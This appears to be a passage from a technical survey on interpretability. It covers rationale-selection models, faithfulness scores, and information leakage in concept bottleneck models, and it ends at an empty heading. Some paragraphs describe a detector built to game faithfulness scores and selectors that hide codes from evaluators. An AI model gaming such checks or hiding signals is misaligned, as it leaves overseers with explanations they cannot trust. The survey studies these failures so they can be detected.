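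Two other common scores measure how the model's confidence in its answer changes when part of the input is removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence after removing the rationale. Sufficiency measures how well the model maintains its confidence when given only the rationale. If a model is 70% confident in "positive" for a full review and 40% confident without the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

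A different weakness of these scores is that they depend on fragments of text that don't look like ordinary reviews. Hsia and colleagues added a detector that recognises whether an input is a full review, a rationale or a review with its rationale removed. Their system behaved exactly as before on full reviews, but on fragments it reported whatever confidence would produce a good score. Comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based rationales and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words, although the answers and rationales were unchanged. A developer would have to cheat deliberately to build this detector, but even without cheating, a model's confidence on fragments may be a poor guide because it wasn't trained on such text.

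Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(Eᵥ; y | xᵥ)

The last term is the conditional mutual information between the label and the fact that the selector chose these inputs, given their values. It is zero only if the selection is not encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough weight α, any selection method that does not encode will score above one that does. EVAL-X alone lacks this property. In the coin example, it scores the selector that hides c above one that always shows c, because the second selector hides nothing but c is useless by itself. The proof assumes exact probabilities. In practice, trained models estimate them, and their errors can make a non-encoding selector score too low or an encoding one score too high.

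### Three remedies and their limits

Training the parts separately, as FRESH does, removes the reward for inventing a code, because the selector gets no feedback from the predictor. But the classifier that supplies the importance scores processes the whole text, and its scores can depend on the answer it predicts. The final predictor is trained on the resulting selections and can pick up any pattern in them. Jethani and colleagues make the same objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that retrains a model on masked inputs.

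Their alternative, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets of the input, the same way EVAL-X is trained. The selector then has to find inputs that this predictor can already use. An arbitrary code is useless because the predictor was never trained to read it. On the handwritten digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% from the pixels it selected. Two radiologists ranked REAL-X's selections on 50 chest X-rays against those of three jointly trained methods, based on whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next method had 2.29.

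REAL-X can still leave out the input that determines which evidence is relevant. Puli and colleagues tested it on images in which a colour patch determines whether the upper or the lower animal picture supplies the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the relevant animal. A tight limit on length makes this omission hard to avoid, since one patch cannot show both the animal and the colour that makes it relevant. In simulated data without such a tight limit, REAL-X selected the controlling input every time, while the jointly trained methods often left it out.

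Yu and colleagues' remedy is to penalize the selector when the unselected text still reveals the label. A third model tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and the penalty applies unless that model does worse than the predictor by a set margin. For the selector that predicts the label before choosing its words, the penalty lowered accuracy from the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the predictor's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. For the swamp-water beer, this selector now picked "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The rationales were still incomplete, since 73.6% is far above the 50% that guessing would give.

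Even complete rationales would not rule out a code. Zheng and colleagues observe that a selector could pass on all the evidence and add its signal to it, for example by including the first word of the review or the first two. The predictor could then rely on the signal and ignore the evidence, and the longer rationale would look more convincing than a short one. The coin example exposes another gap. Once the selector has taken out a, the remaining flips b and c say nothing about the label, so the selector pays no penalty for hiding c. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, which scores rationales by how well the remaining inputs predict the label, gives this selector the best possible score. (They say the same of FRESH, but they describe it as a score for unselected text, whereas Jain and colleagues' method trains a predictor on selected text.)

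### Understanding the selector

All three remedies restrict what the selector can signal, but a user may still not know why it chose certain words. Zheng and colleagues tested how predictable two trained selectors were by replacing single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". They counted only replacements that left the model's answer unchanged, and the rationale changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples of the selector's behaviour and then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is close to guessing.

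A selector can be unstable without sending the predictor a code, since several selections may support the same answer equally well. But if people can't predict what it will select, they would also have trouble recognising a code. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale model is interpretable only if people understand its selector, and that accepting an unexplained rationale is little different from accepting an unexplained answer.

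Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to redefine the rationale openly as support for a decision already made. In their scheme, predict-select-verify, the model first answers from the full text. A selector then looks for a passage from which the same model gives the same answer, and the system checks that it does. Because the model answers first, the selector cannot influence the answer and the model loses no accuracy. A developer can also train a classifier to mark such a passage together with its answer.

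The drawback is that the model no longer computes its answer from the rationale alone. The check shows that the passage would have been enough for the answer, but the model may have relied on something else in the text. Zheng and colleagues add that a model may behave arbitrarily when most of its input is missing, which weakens the check. Jacovi and Goldberg try to reduce this problem by including texts with randomly hidden words in the training. Citations that a system adds by post-rationalization have the same limitation, since a cited passage may support the answer even if the model didn't rely on it.

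### When the rationale is not enough

Predicting from the rationale alone assumes that the rationale contains everything needed for the answer. This is reasonable when the task is to find a statement in a text, but less so when the question needs background knowledge, which may not be in the input. If it is not, a selector cannot extract it, and the rationale has to be newly written text.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested the assumption with human-written explanations. One question in CoS-E, a collection of commonsense questions with explanations, is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The explanation makes sense as a reply to the question,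 but a predictor given only the explanation and the choices has to guess what the question was.

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one predictor on explanations alone and another on explanations together with the questions. Without the questions, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 84.8% on one version of CoS-E and from 80.8% to 68.6% on another. On E-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it fell by only about 1 percentage point, probably because the dataset's creators had asked for explanations that could stand on their own. A complete system would lose at least this much accuracy, since it would have to generate its own explanations. When a model wrote the explanations from the questions, accuracy without the questions fell to 53.5% and 45.5% on the two versions of CoS-E.

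Giving the question back to the predictor would recover some of the accuracy but reopen a side channel. A designer can instead require self-contained explanations, but this encourages explanations that state the answer, which lets the predictor succeed without any reasoning.

Explanations that take that shortcut score higher on ordinary measures of quality. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined explanations for yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A good explanation is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Human-written explanations of this kind averaged 0.138 on the score Wiegreffe and colleagues had used, which measures how much an explanation improves a predictor's accuracy. Adding a sentence that stated the answer raised the average to 0.406. That sentence alone also scored 0.406, so the facts contributed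 nothing to the higher score.

RORA tries to discount wording that gives the answer away. A small model learns to guess the answer from the explanation alone, and the words it relies on most are likely to be the ones that reveal it. A text generator then rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, and the final evaluator is trained on all the versions in a way that discourages it from using the parts that vary. Adding the answer to the original explanations barely changed their RORA score, from 0.115 to 0.119, while the bare answers scored 0.038. RORA also ranked explanations written by four language models in the same order as human judges did. The method depends on the small model finding the revealing words, and it might miss subtler signals. RORA also measures only how informative an explanation is, so a high score would not show that the system that wrote it used it to reach its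 answer.

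## Building a concept bottleneck and why its concepts leak

A selector can signal an answer because it chooses which words to pass on. A concept bottleneck removes that choice. People fix a list of concepts in advance, and the system must give a value for every concept on every input, then answer from these values alone, as with the mushroom form. The idea is old, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave a simple method for building it into a neural network and compared several ways of training it.

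### Two parts and two losses

Each training example consists of an input x, its correct label y, and a value for each of k concepts. The concept encoder g turns the input into k scores, one per concept, and the label predictor f turns those scores into an answer, so the model computes f(g(x)). To turn an ordinary image classifier into a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and train each unit to match one concept. People need to supply concept values only for the training examples.

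Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the values people supplied, and the label loss measures how far the answer is from the correct label. Koh and colleagues combine them in three ways.

In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept loss, and the predictor learns to compute labels from the true concept values. The predictor isn't trained on the encoder's scores, so it cannot learn to use any extra information in them. The drawback is that the predictor receives those scores in use, and they are noisier than the true values it was trained on.

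Sequential training also trains the encoder first, but it then trains the predictor on the encoder's scores. The predictor can learn to adjust for the encoder's usual mistakes and to exploit any other regularity in the scores that helps predict the label.

Joint training minimises both losses together:

total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

Now the encoder can change its scores whenever this helps the predictor. The number λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. As λ approaches zero, the system becomes an ordinary classifier, because training does less and less to make its units match the concepts they are named after.

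For yes-or-no concepts, the designer must also decide whether the encoder passes on a hard concept, which is a plain yes or no, or a soft concept, which is a real-valued score. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, the predictor receives logits, the raw scores from which the encoder computes its probabilities. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to logits of 4.6 and 6.9, so inputs with nearly equal probabilities can have clearly different logits. Logits seem to make training easier, since passing on probabilities instead raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%. But they also leave more room for information that the concept's name does not cover.

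### Results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues used two tasks. The first was to identify the bird species in 11,788 photographs covering 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten graded findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For the knees, the table gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the correct grade that weights large mistakes more heavily.

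| Model | Error in knee grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not make predictions on the knee X-rays worse, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary classifier. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. But its concepts were far more accurate than those Koh and colleagues recovered from the ordinary classifier after training. A probe trained on the ordinary classifier's activations got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong.

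Concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary classifier's error rate was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Many species share each concept, so the background predicts a concept less well than it predicts a species.

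However, the concept values in both datasets depend partly on the labels. The people who described the birds often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is recorded as having black wings, even in a photograph where the wings are hidden. For the knees, radiologists had assessed most of the findings only in patients who had definite arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. An encoder trained on these values can predict them well by first recognising the species or the disease and then inferring the concepts from it.

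### Why a score carries more than its label

Leakage can occur even without joint training, when the encoder has no chance to adapt to the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and every five from a set of handwritten digit images and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image. After the encoder had finished training, a second network learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two probabilities. Half of the digits were odd, so the correct concept values would allow no better than 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%.

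This happens because a classifier's probability also depends on how far an image is from the boundary the encoder learns between fours and other images. The probability falls as an image lies further on the "no" side, so if two images score 0.01 and 0.03, the difference gives some information about where each lies among the others. Mahinpei and colleagues measured this along the direction in which the images vary most. An image's position along that direction had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5", and was enough on its own to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

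*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a small geometric example. Four clusters of points lie at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point is in the upper half, and the labels of the clusters, from bottom to top, are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Each half contains both labels equally often, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. But if the encoder computes the concept's probability by applying the sigmoid function to the height, the four clusters score about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and a predictor can match each score to its label. In the paper's experiment, predictions from soft scores were 85.6% accurate on average, compared with 49.5% for predictions from yes-or-no concept values.

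Joint training adds a reward for leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example in which the concepts "fur" and "tail" are true of both cats and dogs, so they cannot distinguish the two. The encoder can still score "fur" slightly higher for cats and "tail" slightly higher for dogs, and the predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the scores. Suppose a cat's scores are 0.91 for "fur" and 0.89 for "tail" instead of 0.90 each. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the concept loss rises by about 0.0001, because the improvement on "fur" almost cancels the worsening on "tail". The label loss can fall from 0.69, the value for an even guess between two animals, to nearly zero. This change would lower the joint loss even if λ were 1,000, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds.

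### Missing concepts

A model gains most from leakage when the list of concepts lacks something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half of the time, in which the label is "yes" if at least two are true. They jointly trained a model with units for only two of the concepts and measured its AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

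The true values of two concepts cannot give an AUC above 0.875. They determine the label unless they differ, in which case the missing concept decides it. They differ in half of the positive examples and half of the negative ones, so a quarter of all positive-negative pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, which lowers the AUC by 0.125. A network trained on the two true values reached exactly 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the missing concept. Each score alone predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

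In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found the same on the knee X-rays by training models with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the radiologists' true value for one finding gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. Jointly trained models with one score had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. A joint model with all ten scores had an error of 0.42, so a single leaky score could predict the grade almost as accurately as all ten.

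A list of concepts is complete if it captures everything in the input that is relevant to the label. In symbols, I(Y; X | C) = 0, where X is the input, C is the true concept values and Y is the correct label. Completeness depends on the list and the task, so no architecture can ensure it, unlike the similar condition for a strict chain, which concerns the system's own answer.

Havasi and colleagues turn the condition into a completeness score, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), which is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. In the three-concept task, the label carries one bit of information. Two concepts determine the label half of the time and otherwise give no information about it, so they supply half a bit and their completeness is 0.5. The score ignores anything the input doesn't show. If belly colour separates two species but the belly is out of view, leaving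 belly colour off the list of concepts does not lower completeness.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are normally incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. In the paper's tests on birds, removing concepts hurt independently trained models most, since they are the least able to compensate by leaking. The paper concludes that some leakage is worth having. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) warns that in models with incomplete lists, correcting a wrong concept can make the answer worse.

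### What the concept encoder responds to

A concept score may not come from the part of the image that its name suggests, even if it carries no extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score, for bird concepts that the models predicted correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. Joint and independent models behaved alike, so training the two parts separately did not help.

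Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so the maps are weak evidence on their own. But the result is unsurprising given how the bird concepts were labelled. If every member of a species has the same recorded leg colour, the shape of the head can predict that colour as well as the leg does.

More recent systems avoid the labelling work by having a language model propose the concepts and a model trained on images and text score how well each one fits an image. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used random strings of letters, or terms from Roman law, as the concepts in these systems and still got over 85% accuracy on photographs of 100 kinds of object.

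This happens because, in several such systems, the encoder multiplies a list of image features by one matrix and the predictor multiplies the result by another. Two multiplications in a row equal a single one, so with at least as many independent concept scores as features, the system can compute anything an ordinary linear classifier can, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues therefore put a non-linear step into the encoder, which lowered accuracy with irrelevant concepts by about 25 points. They present this as forcing predictions through the concepts, but the model still did far better than the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. Replacing the concepts with a nonsense list is an easy way to test any concept bottleneck, and one with a non-linear encoder can still fail.

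### Repairs that keep the scores soft

Training the encoder without the task removes the reward for leakage but not the geometry behind it, so the odd-or-even network still reached 69%. The knee results fit this explanation. Sequential models with one finding did far worse than joint ones, but for nine of the ten findings they did better than the finding's true value, by up to 0.09. Leakage gets worse with more concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of digit images and defined each concept as being on one side of a plane. A network given soft scores for one such concept classified digits as odd or even with 59.2% accuracy. With a hundred concepts, accuracy rose to 92.4%, close to the 99% possible from the pixels.

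Independent training also stops the predictor from learning to use leaked information. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest it may be the only training method that works as intended.

Another idea is to add spare units without labels, in the hope that they capture any concepts missing from the list. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on the three-concept task. The spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and its AUC for that concept varied widely around 0.4 from run to run. The two named scores still predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.69, compared with 0.75 before the spare unit was added. Spare units also create a side channel, since the predictor takes them as input along with the concepts.

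A designer can also train the scores to be uncorrelated, to try to stop each one from carrying information about other concepts. But one uncorrelated quantity can still determine another. If a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b is a², their correlation is zero, although a determines b. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, a method that decorrelates a network's internal units and aligns some of them with concepts. The network's task was to decide whether a digit was less than 4. Its units passed the method's own purity checks, but a classifier could still use each unit to predict any of the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". The checks missed this partly because they reduce each unit's output to a single number, while the later layers receive a grid of values from it.

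Penalising the extra information directly is more promising. Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss that makes each score predictable from its concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the score toward 3 for yes and −3 for no, and adds random noise that makes small deviations hard to read. The designer still has to choose the weight of this loss, and a large enough improvement in label prediction can outweigh it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a similar penalty reduced leakage substantially even after the researchers removed many of the concepts.

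### Passing on only yes or no

Rounding each score to yes or no removes the decimals and most of the leak with them. In Lockhart and colleagues' version of the odd-or-even test, accuracy fell from 67.3% with soft scores to 50.5% with hard ones. But rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about the concept. In one of their artificial datasets, the concept is impossible to determine for points with one of the labels, so uncertainty about the concept is good evidence for that label. Soft scores gave 99.7% accuracy on this dataset and hard ones 51.9%.

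Lockhart and colleagues' compromise uses dropout, which switches off random units in a network. They run the encoder many times with dropout on, round each result to yes or no, and pass on the share of yes votes. This recovered 95.2% accuracy on the dataset with real doubt and stayed at 50.2% on the odd-or-even test. Averaging the soft scores without rounding them gave 64.9% on the odd-or-even test. The share of yes votes is still a real number, and when the votes split, it shows how close an input is to the boundary, which they count as legitimate uncertainty.

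Havasi and colleagues keep the concepts hard and improve the encoder. An ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately. If an animal has either fur or scales and the image does not settle which, the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5, and a quarter of the samples drawn from these probabilities will include both. Their autoregressive encoder samples the concepts one at a time and takes the earlier ones into account, so once it has sampled "fur", it can rule out "scales". The predictor, trained on true concepts, makes a prediction from each of 200 sampled sets of concepts, and the system averages the predictions.

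On the bird photographs, Havasi and colleagues counted how often a model got all 112 concepts right at once.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the joint model made at least one mistake on almost every form but still named the right species 82.1% of the time. With λ at 0.1, its forms were as accurate as the independent model's, but its species accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher. Counting correct concepts therefore exposes leakage in the first joint model but can miss it in the second, because the count does not reflect the concepts' decimal values.

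The autoregressive model came within a percentage point of the best soft model at identifying bird species, and it slightly beat all the soft models on a task with hospital records. Some of the hard models' advantage may come from their longer training and, for the birds, a more flexible predictor. The autoregressive model took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, while the soft ones took under an hour. Its explanation is also less tidy than a single form, because the answer is an average over many forms and so still depends on the probabilities behind them.

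### How much a yes-or-no form can hold

Hard concepts limit how much information each entry can carry, but a long form can still carry a lot. Identifying one of 200 species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, while a form with 112 yes-or-no entries can carry up to 112 bits. Eight entries would be enough to give every species its own number, and an encoder with no constraints on how it fills them in could use them as a code for the species.

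Concept accuracy limits this. If every entry has to be true, the encoder can produce only one form for a given bird. With at most one wrong entry, it can produce any of 113 forms, which is 6.8 bits. With at most two, it can produce any of 6,329, or 12.6 bits, which is more than it needs to encode the species name. The predictor could read such a code without access to the correct form. For example, it could read one bit by checking whether the number of yes entries is odd or even, which the encoder can always set by changing at most one entry. More elaborate codes can send 11 bits by changing at most two of the 112 entries.

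Two wrong entries out of 112 is an error rate of 1.8%. Koh and colleagues' models got 3.1% to 3.4% of the bird concepts wrong, or three to four entries per bird, so an average accuracy of 97% does not rule out a code. These figures are only limits on what is possible. A predictor trained on true concepts cannot learn a code, which is a good reason to combine hard concepts with independent training.

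Predicting concepts accurately does not prevent leakage if the concepts are irrelevant to what people think the system is doing. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested their random planes with hard values. A network could tell odd digits from even ones 55.8% of the time with one plane, 73.3% with ten and 78.3% with a hundred. Each value records only which side of a meaningless plane an image is on, but together the values show roughly where the image lies.

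Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, respond to this by replacing the learned predictor with a fixed table of concepts and classes. A language model lists the concepts that belong to each class, and the system scores a class by adding the probabilities of its concepts. Because the table is fixed, the final step cannot learn to use an irrelevant concept. But the encoder now also learns from the class label, and the training data mark each image only with concepts from its correct class. Training therefore rewards an encoder that recognises a goldfish first and then reports the features a goldfish is supposed to have.

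## Measuring leakage and deciding how much to accept

Two concept bottleneck models can be equally accurate even though only one of them relies heavily on leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two such models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both predicted practically every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true concept values, one model's accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell by about 67 percentage points. The models differed only in λ, the weight that training gives to predicting the concepts, which was 0.1 for the model that stayed perfect and 0.01 for the other.

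### Comparing the model with the true concepts

A simple measure of leakage is surplus accuracy, the amount by which a model beats the best predictor that works from the true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, adapt it from earlier work by Marconato and colleagues:

Λ = max(A − A*, 0)

Here A is the model's accuracy and A* is the accuracy of the best predictor. The test images showed ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags, and the concepts were eight broad categories. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops", so the concepts don't distinguish between them, and the true concept values allow at most 60.0% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, a surplus of 31.2 points.

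Their own design, CREAM, connects each class only to the concepts a person has marked as relevant to it. Without a side channel, it reached 57.1% accuracy, so it had no surplus. When they removed these restrictions and stopped treating the categories as mutually exclusive, accuracy rose to 90.3% and the surplus to 30.3 points.

Surplus accuracy misses leakage when the list of concepts is complete, because the true values then allow 100% accuracy, as they do for the birds, which leaves no room for a surplus. Mistakes in the concepts can also hide leakage by lowering the model's accuracy. A side channel produces a surplus without leakage. CREAM reached 92.4% on the clothing with its optional side channel switched on. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt models with side channels from the measure.

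Parisini and colleagues' test with the true concept values also works for complete lists. Their intervention score is

S = A_ref − A_int

A_int is the accuracy of the model's label predictor when it receives the true concept values. A_ref is the accuracy of the same kind of predictor trained on the true values. Subtracting A_int from A_ref excludes errors that any such predictor would make, so they don't count as leakage.

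### Measuring the extra information

Both of these measures depend on accuracy, so they register leaked information only if it changes an answer. Parisini and colleagues also measure the information itself. Let cᵢ be the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ the model's score for it and y the correct label. The entropy H(y) is the average number of bits needed to settle the label. Concept-task leakage is the extra information about the label in a score, as a share of that entropy:

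CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

For example, suppose a model gives eight mushrooms these scores for "white gills".

| Score | True value | Poisonous | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | no | 0 | 2 |

Half of the mushrooms are poisonous, so H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether the gills are white makes one label three times as likely as the other either way. That leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so the true concept supplies 0.189 bits. The scores determine the label for four mushrooms and give no information about the other four, so they supply 0.5 bits. Concept-task leakage is therefore 0.5 − 0.189, or about 0.31.

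Every score in the table is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. Surplus accuracy is zero, because the best guess is right for six of the eight mushrooms whether it is based on the scores or the true values. The leaked information could still matter once the predictor combines this score with others.

Interconcept leakage measures how much more closely two scores are related than the true concepts are:

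ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread). The two are correlated, but doctors need to assess them separately. If the score for grade also contains information about stage, a doctor who corrects the grade may unintentionally change the model's estimate of the stage.

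Both measures were close to zero for models with hard concepts, as they should be. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, was well above zero for the same models. Across six artificial datasets, the intervention score had correlations of 0.54 to 0.84 with concept-task leakage and 0.48 to 0.86 with interconcept leakage.

Both measures can miss a signal spread over two scores. Suppose the last digit of the "white gills" score is odd for a random half of the mushrooms. The encoder then chooses the last digit of the "cup" score so that the two digits are both odd or both even if the mushroom is poisonous, and one odd and one even if it is not. If half of the mushrooms are poisonous, neither digit alone gives any information about the label, and the two digits are independent of each other, so neither measure detects the signal. A predictor can still recover the label by comparing the two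 digits.

This gap matters more if training itself minimises the measure. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, add concept-task leakage to the training loss of models that classify text and images. They leave interconcept leakage out of the loss because the two kinds rose and fell together in their earlier models. But an encoder under this pressure could move the information into combinations of scores, so a low score after such training is weaker evidence than a low score without it. (Their formula for interconcept leakage also divides by different entropies, so their figures are not directly comparable with Parisini and colleagues'.)

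Parisini and colleagues used their leakage scores to compare causes of leakage. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, and using a label predictor that was too simple increased it in seven of nine. For example, if the label depends on whether two concepts occur together, a linear predictor cannot compute this from the concept values, so training rewards the encoder for putting the combination into the concept scores. Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it from soft models.

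They therefore advise designers to first train several predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If only a more flexible predictor does well, the bottleneck needs that predictor. If none does, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. When the list was complete and the predictor suitable, soft models with a high λ were about as accurate as hard ones, so the designer had little to gain from leakage.

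### A near-zero score from a model that bypasses its concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) calculated both leakage scores for four designs on an artificial task. The models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types. The researchers set the rule that determines a robot's type from body parts such as its head, knees and feet. They used concepts that annotators might list after seeing a limited sample, so the concepts covered only six of the ten kinds of foot.

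| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model (a vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck (a random vector for each concept) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These figures come from a single training run per design, so the smaller differences may be chance. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that the energy-based model predicts the label from the image and uses the concept values only after someone intervenes. The model looks almost free of leakage because its label predictor doesn't need extra information in the concept scores, so they contain little of it.

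A leakage score measures only what the concept scores contain, so it cannot detect a side channel. A designer has to check separately that the answer comes from those scores, by inspecting the architecture or by intervening.

### What interventions test

To intervene on a hard concept, the tester just changes a yes to a no or the reverse. With a soft concept, the tester also has to decide which numbers represent yes and no. If the model passes on logits, a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's scores for yes and the 5th percentile for no. Kalampalikis and colleagues follow this convention, while Espinosa Zarlenga uses +5 and −5.

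Almudévar and colleagues object that these replacements have no sound basis. If a score also carries other information, no single number is the right one for yes, and overwriting the score changes the other information too. They add that the convention ignores how the scores are distributed. Suppose half of all birds have black wings and the model scores all of them higher than the rest. The 95th percentile of all scores is the 90th percentile among black-winged birds, so the tester enters a stronger yes than most real cases produce. For a feature that only 2% of birds have, the 95th percentile is the score of a bird without the feature, so the tester enters a no when intending a yes.

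An intervention can therefore lower accuracy just because the tester entered an unusual number. Parisini and colleagues treat poor performance under intervention as certain evidence of leakage. That claim seems too strong for models that pass on logits. They do not treat good performance as proof that leakage is absent.

As a control, Skirzyński and colleagues intervened with the model's own answers. If a model scored "round head" at 0.8, they replaced the score with a plain yes. The answer stays the same, so any change in accuracy must come from replacing the score. They tried this with three sets of concepts that AI systems had chosen or labelled. On the robots they intervened on, the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy fell by 5 to 11 percentage points with its own answers and by 5 to 15 with the true values. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the original scores. Skirzyński and colleagues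 attribute this to leakage, but these models used the percentile convention, so unusual numbers may have contributed.

In the same control, the energy-based model was given its own answers and lost 6 points on the concepts in the leakage table and 40 to 45 points on the three automated sets, because the intervention meant it could no longer predict from the image.

Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar contrast with photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% in a model trained on human-labelled concepts. The same correction lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% in a model whose concepts came from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. These figures also come from one training run, but correction didn't help the CLIP-labelled model on a set of skin images either.

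Whether an intervention helps also depends on who supplies the corrections. In the robot task, a simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. With results from the true and incomplete concept lists combined, the expert's corrections gave the ordinary bottleneck 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, and the language model's gave 11%. The language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

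In some designs, leaked information remains after an intervention. A concept embedding model computes two vectors from the input for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. An intervention selects one vector, but both still contain information from the input. Parisini and colleagues found that these vectors clustered by label at every training setting they tried, even though the concepts were binary. Correcting a concept can therefore improve such a model's answers without making them depend only on the concepts.

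### A penalty on extra information

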